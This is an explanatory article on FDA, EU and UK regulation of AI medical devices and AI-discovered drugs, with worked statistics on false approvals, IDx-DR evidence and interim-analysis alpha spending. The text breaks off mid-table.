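# Regulatory approval of AI medical products and the evidence standards for sequential and adaptive trials

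## What regulators decide about AI medical products, and what counts as a false approval

Medical regulators are public bodies that decide whether a company may sell a drug, device or diagnostic test. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A growing number of the products it reviews use machine learning, which means their behaviour comes from a mathematical model fitted to example data. Older software followed rules written by a programmer. A typical machine learning product examines a brain scan and alerts a specialist if it finds signs of a stroke. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026. Of these, 1,230 are in radiology, and none uses generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots.

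Regulators cannot observe the true performance of an AI medical product, so they use results from a limited number of patients to judge how it will perform on everyone else. They will sometimes reject a good product and sometimes make a false approval, which means authorising a product, or an update to one, that does not meet the standard the test was meant to check. One careful test keeps the risk of false approval small and known. Repeating the test increases that risk, and software makes the test easy to repeat.

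### When software is a medical device

The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* sets out the US legal definition of a device. The definition covers products intended by their makers to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, unless they achieve their main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised. Software that estimates blood pressure from a wrist sensor is therefore a device. A pill that lowers blood pressure is a drug, even if a company discovered it with the help of AI.

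Congress has excluded much health software from the definition of a medical device. The exclusions cover programs for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). They also cover some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that still counts as a device can run inside a machine such as a scanner or stand alone. Regulators call the standalone kind "software as a medical device".

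U.S. law also holds drugs and devices to different standards, requiring "substantial evidence" of effectiveness for drugs and "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness for devices.

### The three US routes

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk), and the class largely determines how a device reaches the market.

- **510(k).** The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the US market. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* requires the same intended use, and either the same technology or evidence that the different technology is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.
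- **De Novo.** This route is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The FDA places it in class I or II, and it can then serve as a predicate for later devices.
- **Premarket approval.** A class III device generally needs this, the most demanding review, in which the company must supply evidence for the device in its own right.

Of the devices in Mesko's count, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. So for about 96% of them, the legal question was whether the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) accepts that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a predicate without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI device meets the other requirements.

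The FDA "clears" devices on the 510(k) route and reserves "approval" for premarket approval. A false approval can happen on any of the routes, but what counts as one depends on the route's standard. On the 510(k) route, it means clearing a device that is actually less safe or effective than its predicate. Clearing a mediocre device that matches its predicate is not a false approval in this sense.

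### Training, tuning and testing

A developer building a stroke detector divides the available scans into three sets. The developer fits the model on the training set and uses the tuning set to choose settings, such as the score above which the software raises an alert. The test set is kept separate from both and used only to measure performance.

The separation matters because a model can do very well on its training cases by picking up quirks that no other patient shares. Tuning causes a milder form of this problem. A developer who tries thirty settings and keeps the best will tend to pick one that did well on the tuning cases partly by luck, so its score on those cases overstates how well the model works. Only cases not used in training or tuning give a fair estimate, and two scans of one patient should not be split between development and testing. According to the legal news service Mondaq,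 the FDA's draft guidance asks companies to document the independence of the data, among other things.

The word "validation" regularly causes confusion because machine-learning developers often use it to mean tuning, while the FDA uses it to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency wants companies to stop using the word for training and tuning in their submissions.

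After a product goes on sale, a locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer issues a new version, while a changing algorithm continues to learn from new patient data, so its output for the same input may change. When Feng, Emerson and Simon published *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* in 2019, the FDA had approved only locked algorithms. The review system is designed for devices that change little after the decision, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and a later change generally requires a new submission. The main exception is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises together with the device and which lets the manufacturer make listed updates without a new submission.

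### One test, worked through

Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of most detectors. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. ContaCT, which checks brain scans for blocked large arteries, achieved 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity in the study that Feng and colleagues describe.

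Suppose a company must show that its detection software has a sensitivity above 80%. It runs the software on scans from 200 patients who have the disease, and the software flags 172 of them, or 86%. But those patients might have been easy cases.

A hypothesis test deals with this by assuming that the true sensitivity is 80% or lower, which is called the null hypothesis, and calculating how likely the observed result, or a better one, would then be. At exactly 80%, the software would flag 160 of 200 patients on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.7 patients. The binomial formula gives a 2.8% chance of flagging 171 or more and a 1.8% chance of flagging 172 or more. A common convention allows at most a 2.5% chance, so 172 is the lowest passing score.

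Companies usually report the same test as a confidence limit. The lower limit is the smallest true sensitivity that the data do not rule out at the 2.5% level. With 172 patients flagged, the limit is 80.4%, which meets the threshold, but with 171 it is 79.8%, which does not.

What the rule does to detectors of different quality follows from the same formula.

| True sensitivity | Chance of passing (172 or more of 200) | Right decision |
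|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.01% | Refuse |
| 80% | 1.8% | Refuse |
| 85% | 39% | Approve |
| 90% | 97% | Approve |

The type I error rate, alpha, is the probability that a test declares success when the product does not meet the standard. Here it is at most 1.8%, and it reaches that value only for a detector whose true sensitivity is exactly 80%. A detector with a true sensitivity of 75% passes about once in 10,000 attempts. The false approvals from a single, properly run test are therefore mostly near misses, and hardly ever really bad products.

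Power is the probability that a test declares success when the product does meet the standard. It is 97% for the detector with 90% sensitivity and 39% for the one with 85%. By the usual approximation, the company would need about 470 patients with the disease to give the 85% detector an 80% chance of passing. A failed test on 200 patients is therefore weak evidence against a product, and a company may have a good reason to try again.

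Sensitivity alone is a poor standard, since software that flags everybody scores 100%. If the company must also show specificity above 80% on 200 patients without the disease, a false success becomes no more likely, because the product has to pass both tests. The second test does lower power, the chance that a good product passes. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity passes both tests about 95% of the time.

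Many tests compare a product with an existing one instead of a fixed number, and they seldom require it to be better on every measure. The noninferiority margin is the largest loss of performance that still counts as acceptable. Feng and colleagues propose that an update should be noninferior on every measure and superior on at least one. Under a hypothetical margin of 3 percentage points, a new version of ContaCT with 85% sensitivity and 92% specificity would qualify, but one with 83% sensitivity would not, however good its specificity. Approving the version with 85% sensitivity would not count as a false approval under this rule, even though it misses more patients than the existing version, because whoever chose the margin accepted a loss of that size.

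The share of approved products that are bad depends both on these rates and on how many bad products companies submit, which no single test can measure.

### How repetition enters

All the figures so far assume one product, one set of patients and one look at the result. Practice differs from this in four ways.

If a company checks a trial's results after 100, 150 and 200 patients, and can declare success at any of these points by the 2.5% rule, a detector on the 80% line has three chances to pass. Analyzing a trial's data before its planned end is called interim analysis. It is legitimate if the company has fixed in advance how to divide the permitted type I error among the analyses, which is called alpha spending.

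Developers can also test several versions on the same test set. Suppose the first version flags 168 of the 200 patients and fails. The developer retrains it, and the second version flags 170 and also fails. The third flags 172 and passes. The third version may be a better detector in general, or it may only do better on those 200 patients. The second explanation is more likely if the developer studied the missed cases between versions, because the test set was then partly used for tuning.

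Regulators face a new decision each time a manufacturer updates an approved product. ContaCT's maker might, to use Feng and colleagues' examples, train on more images, extract different features from them or add information from health records. Any of these changes could improve the product or make it worse. Their paper also notes that manufacturers have changed products merely to give competitors a moving target, prolong patents or sell an old product as new. Such changes are slow and expensive for drugs, but a software company could propose one every month, which would mean 24 tests in two years. If regulators allow each update to be slightly worse than the last, the small losses can accumulate, a process known as bio-creep.

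Finally, when there are several trials or several sponsors (the companies that apply for approval), the rule for combining results determines whether a false success becomes more or less likely. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put an inert drug's chance of a false success at 250 in 10,000 for one trial and 6 in 10,000 for both of two trials, since 0.025 × 0.025 is 0.000625. If a company runs two trials and needs only one to succeed, its chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%. Prasad and Makary, both senior FDA officials when they wrote, were announcing that the default for drugs would now be one pivotal trial (the main study on which an application rests) plus confirmatory evidence. They argue that biological knowledge supplies much of the assurance that a second trial used to give.

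### Twenty tests of useless products

The calculation for passing at least one of two tests extends to any number of tests. Suppose 20 products do not meet their standards, but each is right at the boundary, and each is tested once, independently, at a one-sided level of 2.5%. Each product has a 97.5% chance of failing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.975^20, or about 0.603, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

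Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false success in a set of tests. It rises with the number of tests, even when each one is run honestly and stays within its own error limit. The detector test above has an actual error rate of 1.8%, because patients come in whole numbers, and 20 such tests have a family-wise error rate of about 30%.

It is reasonable to treat results as independent when 20 companies each recruit their own patients, but not when one trial is analyzed repeatedly or several versions of one product are tested. Results at 200 patients include the first 100, so a lucky start carries over into later analyses. Versions of one product share most of their training data and often the whole test set, so if the 200 patients happen to have large, obvious blockages, every version will score well. Even unrelated companies may use the same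 public collection of scans.

Overlap of this sort usually lowers the chance of at least one false pass below 40%. In the extreme case of 20 identical versions and one test set, the chance is only 2.5% because there is effectively one test. But if that test goes wrong, all 20 versions pass together. The average number of false passes is 20 × 0.025, or 0.5, whether the tests are independent or identical, so with shared data false passes occur on fewer occasions but in larger groups.

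The chance of at least one false pass cannot exceed 50%, however the tests depend on each other, provided that each test alone has an error rate of 2.5%. If a developer uses one version's test results to design the next, the new version's error rate on the same patients can be well above 2.5%, and the 50% limit is no longer guaranteed.

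## What evidence an AI product needs before it is sold

The stroke detector example assumed a threshold, a group of patients and a way to tell who really had the disease. In an actual application, the company has to choose all of these and persuade the regulator that it chose well. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives the fullest account of what the agency wants to see from AI devices, and it covers all three routes. It does not bind companies, and it was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finalising it a top priority for the coming fiscal year.

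### From intended use to a preset test

An application begins with the intended use, a statement of what the software does, who uses it and for which patients. The FDA also asks how much of the existing work the software automates and how its output affects decisions. The answers affect how much harm an error can do. With 87% sensitivity, ContaCT misses 13 of every 100 blocked arteries. It only alerts a specialist early, and a radiologist still reads every scan as usual, so those 13 patients should wait about as long as they would have without it. If a company sold the same model as a replacement for the radiologist, nobody would check the 13 scans it missed.

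The company then needs a reference standard, the method for determining whether each test patient has the disease. For cancer, this may be a biopsy. For many imaging tools, it is a panel of specialists, and the FDA wants to know how many there were, what they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their readings varied.

Errors in the reference standard distort the software's score. If a panel says that 200 patients have the disease but 10 of them do not, a perfect detector will flag only 190 of them and score 95%. A panel that can see the software's output is a bigger problem, because its members may gradually come to agree with the software and raise its score without making it any better. The FDA therefore asks how the company kept the output hidden from the people who set the reference standard, and the reference standard hidden from the people who used the software in the study.

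The test patients should generally come from different hospitals than the development data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It gives the example of skin cancer photographs, which sometimes include a ruler. If doctors mostly place rulers beside suspicious moles, a model can score well by detecting rulers, and a test on photographs from the same clinic would miss the problem because they would show the same pattern.

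A product can also perform well on average but poorly in one group of patients, so the FDA asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site, equipment and other factors. These results are often imprecise. If 20 of the 200 patients were scanned on one brand of scanner and the software flags 17 of them, its sensitivity on that brand is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%. The FDA expects a group to be large enough for a proper statistical test only if the company makes a specific claim about that group.

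The company should set the success criteria, hypotheses and sample size in advance, along with a method for controlling the overall type I error rate if it tests several hypotheses. It should also state which version of the software it tested and how that version differs from the one it will sell. The FDA has said it worries that a developer might adjust the model after seeing the test data.

### Testing the software alone and with its users

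A standalone test runs the software on each case and compares the output with the reference standard. It is fairly cheap because it can use stored scans. But when the software advises a clinician who makes the decision, the test does not measure whether the clinician's decisions improve.

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software, often weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The FDA describes reader studies as the usual main evidence for imaging tools that aid clinical decisions.

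Suppose a radiologist finds the cancer in 80 of 100 mammograms that contain one. Two programs each flag 85 of the 100, so a standalone test of sensitivity cannot distinguish them. Program A flags 78 of the cancers she found and 7 of the 20 she missed, while program B flags 70 of those she found and 15 of those she missed. If she keeps all her own findings and accepts every correct flag, her total rises to 87 with program A and 95 with program B. If she dismisses half of the flags on cancers she had missed, the totals are about 84 and 88.

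If ten radiologists in a reader study each read 200 scans, the 2,000 readings are not independent, because some radiologists are better than others and some scans are harder than others. A company that treats the readings as independent in its analysis will get a confidence interval that is too narrow and a type I error rate above the one it reports.

The setting is also artificial, because the readers know that no patient depends on their answer and disease is usually far more common among the cases than in a normal day's work. In a prospective study, researchers write the plan before they enrol patients as they arrive, so the study includes blurred images and inexperienced operators. Even a prospective study may measure only accuracy. To learn whether patients live longer or recover better, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians use the software with similar patients whose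 clinicians do not, preferably with random assignment.

### What the three routes demand

The legal question on each US regulatory route makes some types of study much more likely than others, although the law does not assign one type to each route.

| Route | What the company must show | Usual evidence for an AI device |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is as safe and effective as its predicate | Standalone test on stored cases; a reader study if the tool helps clinicians detect or diagnose disease; sometimes no clinical data |
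| De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for a new type of device | Clinical performance study, sometimes prospective |
| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for a high-risk device | Clinical evidence specific to the device |

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set "special controls", which are requirements for that type of device, such as particular performance tests. Later devices of the same type that take the 510(k) route must meet these requirements.

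A review for substantial equivalence only compares the new device with its predicate. It does not assess whether either device improves health or whether good evidence supported the predicate. That evidence matters more as chains of predicates grow longer. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, cite an estimate that a third of the AI devices on the 510(k) route originate from devices without AI.

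Some companies therefore submit no clinical testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that this was the case for about 20% of the 61 orthopaedic AI devices that went through a conventional 510(k) review. Companies reported a retrospective analysis, which uses existing records or images, for another 72% and a formal prospective trial for 8%.

A 510(k) review can involve close scrutiny of a product's performance testing. In 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai, an Australian company, to exempt four types of radiology software from this review. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency had looked at every device it cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each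 case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies had already obtained authorisation for a similar device. This evidence covers a single product code, and a hold may concern a poorly explained method as well as a bad result, but the reviewers were clearly asking for more than a statement of similarity.

Harrison.ai wanted the exemption for manufacturers that already held a relevant clearance, and offered monitoring after sale and user training in return. The FDA answered that having one device cleared as matching its predicate does not make a company competent to develop the next one. It also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice the software's mistakes. When a program flags a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often needs a biopsy to check whether the flag is right. The FDA's final order of September 2026 keeps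 all four types of software under 510(k) review, according to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026).

### A De Novo case: the IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if it is not treated in time. IDx-DR is a program that analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care office. It refers patients to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, and otherwise advises another test in 12 months. No clinician interprets the photographs, so a reader study would make little sense, and the company had to show that the software was accurate when ordinary clinic staff used it.

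Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues reported the study in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018). They locked the software before the trial and enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after short training. For the reference standard, specialist photographers took a more extensive set of images, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The preset thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

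The reading centre produced a usable grade for 852 patients, and the software gave a result for 819 of them, or 96.1%. Among these 819 patients:

- 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%.
- 621 did not, and the software gave a negative result for 556 of them, a specificity of 89.5%.

The researchers had recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough disease. After correcting for this, they estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%. Both figures were above the thresholds, and in April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. It was the first device on the US market to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

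The trial did not rule out a true sensitivity below 85%, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. By the binomial formula, a device with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect 173 or more of 198 patients about 20% of the time. At the usual 2.5% level, the trial established only that sensitivity was above roughly 82%. The hypothetical stroke detector faced a stricter rule, because its lower confidence limit had to be above the threshold. The specificity result leaves no such doubt, because a device with a true specificity of exactly 82.5% would correctly give a negative result to 556 or more of 621 patients less than once in 10,000 trials.

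The mix of patients also affects how often a positive result is correct. In the trial, 173 of the 238 positive results were correct, or 73%. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, about 48% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

The case for IDx-DR depends on older evidence that treating retinopathy prevents blindness, and on the assumption that patients who get a referral will go to the specialist. The trial did not follow patients to see whether the software saved their sight.

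### How much evidence authorised devices have

Few AI devices have been tested in a trial like this. The FDA's list included 1,614 AI devices as of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). That count is approximate because, as Carey notes, the FDA finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms. The list is growing quickly, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

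The largest recent survey of the evidence is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in PLOS Digital Health. It covers all the devices they could identify up to 5 December 2025. They used software to search the FDA's 510(k) summary pages for study numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, then looked for publications linked to those numbers. They also searched the medical literature for device names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Reviewers extracted the details of each registered trial by hand.

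Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve trials had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Three trials measured a process, such as how quickly work got done, and three measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 had 500 or fewer participants. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials, while cardiovascular medicine had 126 devices and 12 trials.

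The count of three should be read as a minimum. The main count includes a trial only if it was registered and its registration number appears in an FDA summary that the researchers could open, and some summaries were not accessible. A trial that started after clearance could easily be missing from the summary. The paper's own table classes four of the 34 studies in the count as retrospective, although the paper describes them all as prospective. The search found no registered trial for the other 1,323 devices, but they may still have been tested.

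Lin and colleagues got somewhat less bleak results with another method, reading the FDA's public decision summaries for 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023. Of the 305 devices whose summaries described how the company had collected its data, 252 relied on retrospective data, 49 on prospective data and 4 on both. So at least 53 devices, or about 8% of all 691, had some prospective evidence. A company can collect data prospectively without registering a trial, which probably explains part of the gap between this figure and 2.5%. The two papers' findings agree on the strongest types of evidence. Lin and colleagues found six devices with a randomised trial and three with results on patient outcomes.

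The figures on sample size are harder to dismiss. The median was 300 participants among the devices that reported one. If half of those participants had the disease, a detector with a true sensitivity of 85% would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing that its sensitivity was above 80%. Companies that pass such a test with 300 patients have either a much better detector or a lower threshold, and outsiders often cannot tell which, because only 24% of the summaries gave a figure for sensitivity. The FDA sees the full application, so it may know much more than doctors and hospitals generally do when they decide whether to buy the product.

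### Whether every tool needs an outcome trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues want much more evidence. They propose retrospective validation on diverse data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards.

Many of the devices on the list arguably don't need a trial that counts deaths. For example, a program that measures the volume of the heart from a scan does a job that a technician used to do by hand. If its measurements agree closely with the technician's, there is little reason to expect more or fewer deaths, and any difference in deaths during a trial would mostly be due to other things that happen to heart patients. The FDA takes a similar view in its draft guidance. For software that estimates a quantity that doctors already have an accepted way to measure, it suggests a precision study,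 which checks whether the software gives the same answer when someone repeats the measurement or uses different equipment. For software that predicts the course of a disease, it suggests following patients over time.

Triage tools are a harder case. According to the FDA's 2018 announcement of the ContaCT decision, the company submitted a study of 300 stored scans and evidence that the software could notify a specialist sooner than the usual process. It did not have to show that more patients survived. The reasoning is that faster stroke treatment is known to help, so an earlier alert should help too, but this holds only if the alert speeds up treatment. It won't if the hospital has no free operating room, and a specialist who receives too many false alarms may start to ignore them. A study of the time to treatment would test most of this reasoning with far fewer patients than a study of deaths.

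Suppose a triage tool cuts deaths after stroke from 15% to 14%. A randomised trial would need about 19,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The chance would be about 9% with 2,000 patients in total, the minimum that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose. A trial of that size could reliably detect only a fall of at least about four percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from an alert.

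Software that changes who gets a diagnosis or treatment still needs an outcome trial. A screening program might do very well in an accuracy study by finding many small abnormalities that would never have harmed anyone, and no cheaper study can show whether finding them helps patients. It is unclear how many of the authorised devices are of this kind, because Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort them by risk class or by how independently they work. They also did not compare them with devices without AI, so their figures cannot be used to tell whether AI devices have worse evidence than other products on the 510(k) route.

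### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, assess all but the lowest-risk devices under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and in class III, the highest, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A stroke detector that counts as moderate risk in the United States can therefore fall into a higher class in Europe.

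Every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of whether the clinical data support the product's safety, performance and benefits. For software, the European guidance MDCG 2020-1 divides this into three questions: whether the software's output is associated with the medical condition, whether the software calculates that output correctly, and whether the output is useful in the intended patients. The evidence can come from publications, existing data or new studies, though class III devices generally need a clinical investigation.

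Manufacturers may also rely on data from an equivalent device, but Europe defines equivalence more narrowly than the United States does. The two products must have no clinically significant differences in their technical, biological or clinical characteristics. The manufacturer also needs sufficient access to the other product's data, which a competitor has little reason to provide.

Stricter written rules have not always produced much public evidence. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, examined 100 AI products on sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness for 64 of them. Many of those products had entered the market under the looser directives that the 2017 regulation replaced.

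The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. The manufacturer must then meet further requirements on the quality of training and test data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a trial on patient outcomes. Under the Act as adopted, these requirements apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

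In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces regulations from 2002 that were based on older EU directives. They leave some medical software in class I, where the manufacturer declares that its own product complies, but the MHRA has said it intends to move much of this software into higher classes. Transitional rules also let companies sell products that carry the EU's CE mark, so the evidence for a product sold in Britain is often what satisfied a notified body elsewhere in Europe. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises the National Health Service on which products are worth using, based on clinical benefit and cost as well as accuracy, and for some software this is the first outside assessment of whether patients benefit.

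### Drugs found by AI

A drug discovered with the help of AI gets no special approval route and needs the same "substantial evidence" of effectiveness as any other drug. The FDA's separate draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug applications does not cover drug discovery. How a company found a molecule matters little once researchers can measure its effect in patients.

Rentosertib is the most advanced example. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes breathing harder. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported an early randomised trial in *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025). They assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The primary endpoint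 was safety, and a secondary measure was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

Patients on the highest once-daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The difference is about 119 millilitres, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Combining the two groups' reported confidence intervals gives a range from about 10 millilitres worse than placebo to about 250 better. This dose also had the best result of the three, and picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate the effect. The trial justified running a larger one but fell far short of the evidence needed for approval.

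Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage study that normally supports an approval. As a rough guide to the usual scale, the manufacturer of nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, ran two Phase 3 trials with more than 1,000 patients in total and measured the decline in forced vital capacity over 52 weeks. The lead investigator of the rentosertib trial expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

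## Interim analyses: looking at a trial before it ends

A trial that follows patients for a year has partial results long before it ends. If the new treatment is harming people, the researchers should stop giving it to them. If it is clearly better, the comparison group should get it too. And if the trial has almost no chance of succeeding by its planned end, which statisticians call futility, continuing it puts patients at risk needlessly.

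The people running a trial should not be the ones who look at its interim results. A doctor who hears halfway through that the new treatment is barely ahead may stop enrolling patients, and those already enrolled may drop out, even though the early result could easily be due to chance. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guidance on drugs and biological products written with other countries' regulators and industry, recommends an independent data monitoring committee whose members work outside the company and have no other role in the trial. A separate group of statisticians prepares the results for the committee, and ideally nobody else sees them by treatment group. The committee normally tells the company only whether to continue. FDA's device centre is one of the offices behind another draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

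### How the error grows

Suppose a trial compares a useless treatment with a placebo. At each look, the statisticians calculate Z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. Using a two-sided 5% test, they declare a difference if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the looks come at equal intervals and the trial can stop at any of them, the chance of a false finding grows with the number of looks as follows.

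| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false finding | Chance if each look used only new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |

Half of these findings would favour the placebo, so the risk of falsely declaring a benefit, the error that matters for false approval, is about 4% with two looks, 7% with five and 10% with ten.

The chance of a false finding grows more slowly than it would with independent tests because later looks include the patients from earlier ones. With two looks, about a third of the trials with a false finding at the first would still have one at the second, and these trials count only once toward the total. The second look therefore adds 3.3 percentage points to the 5 from the first, while an independent test would add nearly 4.8.

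The chance of a false finding grows more slowly because the looks share patients, but it still reaches about 32% with 50 looks and approaches 100% as the number of looks increases without limit.

### Setting boundaries for the whole trial

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial is still 5%. A trial that analyses its data this way after each successive group of patients has a group sequential design.

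If there are five equal groups of patients and the treatment does nothing, each group contributes an independent random result, X₁ to X₅, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The statistic at look k combines the groups so far:

Z_k = (X₁ + … + X_k) / √k

The correlation between the statistics at looks j and k, where j comes first, is √(j/k). It is 0.71 for the first two looks and 0.89 for the last two. Because these correlations are known in advance, a computer can work out the chance of crossing any set of boundaries c₁ to c₅. The designer needs boundaries that satisfy

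P(|Z₁| ≥ c₁ or |Z₂| ≥ c₂ or … or |Z₅| ≥ c₅) = 0.05

This is one equation with five unknowns, so many sets of boundaries satisfy it, and the designer has to choose a shape. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that start very high and fall in proportion to 1/√k. Their rule is the same as requiring the running total X₁ + … + X_k to reach one fixed height, which is hard to do at the first look, with only a fifth of the patients.

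| Look | Pocock: Z needed | Two-sided p-value | O'Brien-Fleming: Z needed | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but requires a smaller p-value at the final analysis. A final p-value of 0.03 would count as a failure, although it would have passed in a trial with no interim looks. To keep 80% power, a trial with five Pocock looks needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a trial with a single analysis. With O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, the increase is about 3%.

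The O'Brien-Fleming shape also suits regulators better in most cases. A trial that stops early has fewer patients and shorter follow-up, so it provides less information about side effects and particular groups of patients. The FDA draft says there is usually a limit on how early a trial should be analyzed for efficacy, and that rules for stopping early typically require highly persuasive results. Pocock's boundary, by contrast, would let a trial stop after a fifth of its patients with a p-value of 0.016.

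### Spending alpha when the schedule slips

Both methods originally assumed a fixed number of equally spaced looks. That schedule is hard to keep because committees have to find dates when everyone can meet, and patients do not enrol at a constant rate. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem with the alpha-spending function. The designer decides in advance how much of the permitted error the trial may have used by the time it has collected any given fraction t of its information, and does not have to fix every boundary. In simple trials, t is the share of the planned patients whose results are in.

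The function that imitates O'Brien-Fleming boundaries is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. For a one-sided error of 2.5%, z is 2.24. The formula gives about 0.15% when t is 0.5 and the full 2.5% when t is 1, so nearly all of the error allowance remains for the second half of the trial. An alternative function, α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), approximates Pocock's boundary and gives 1.55% at the halfway point.

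At each look, the statisticians calculate how much additional error the function allows. They then set the boundary so that a useless treatment has exactly that chance of crossing it for the first time at that look.

A hypothetical trial tests software that alerts specialists to strokes. Hospitals randomly assign 2,000 patients to care with or without the alert, and the outcome is whether a patient is living independently after 90 days. The plan is to analyze the data after every 400 outcomes, using the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function. The committee meets late for its second look, when 900 outcomes have arrived instead of the planned 800.

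| Look | Outcomes so far | Independent with alert | Independent without alert | Z | Z needed | Error used so far |
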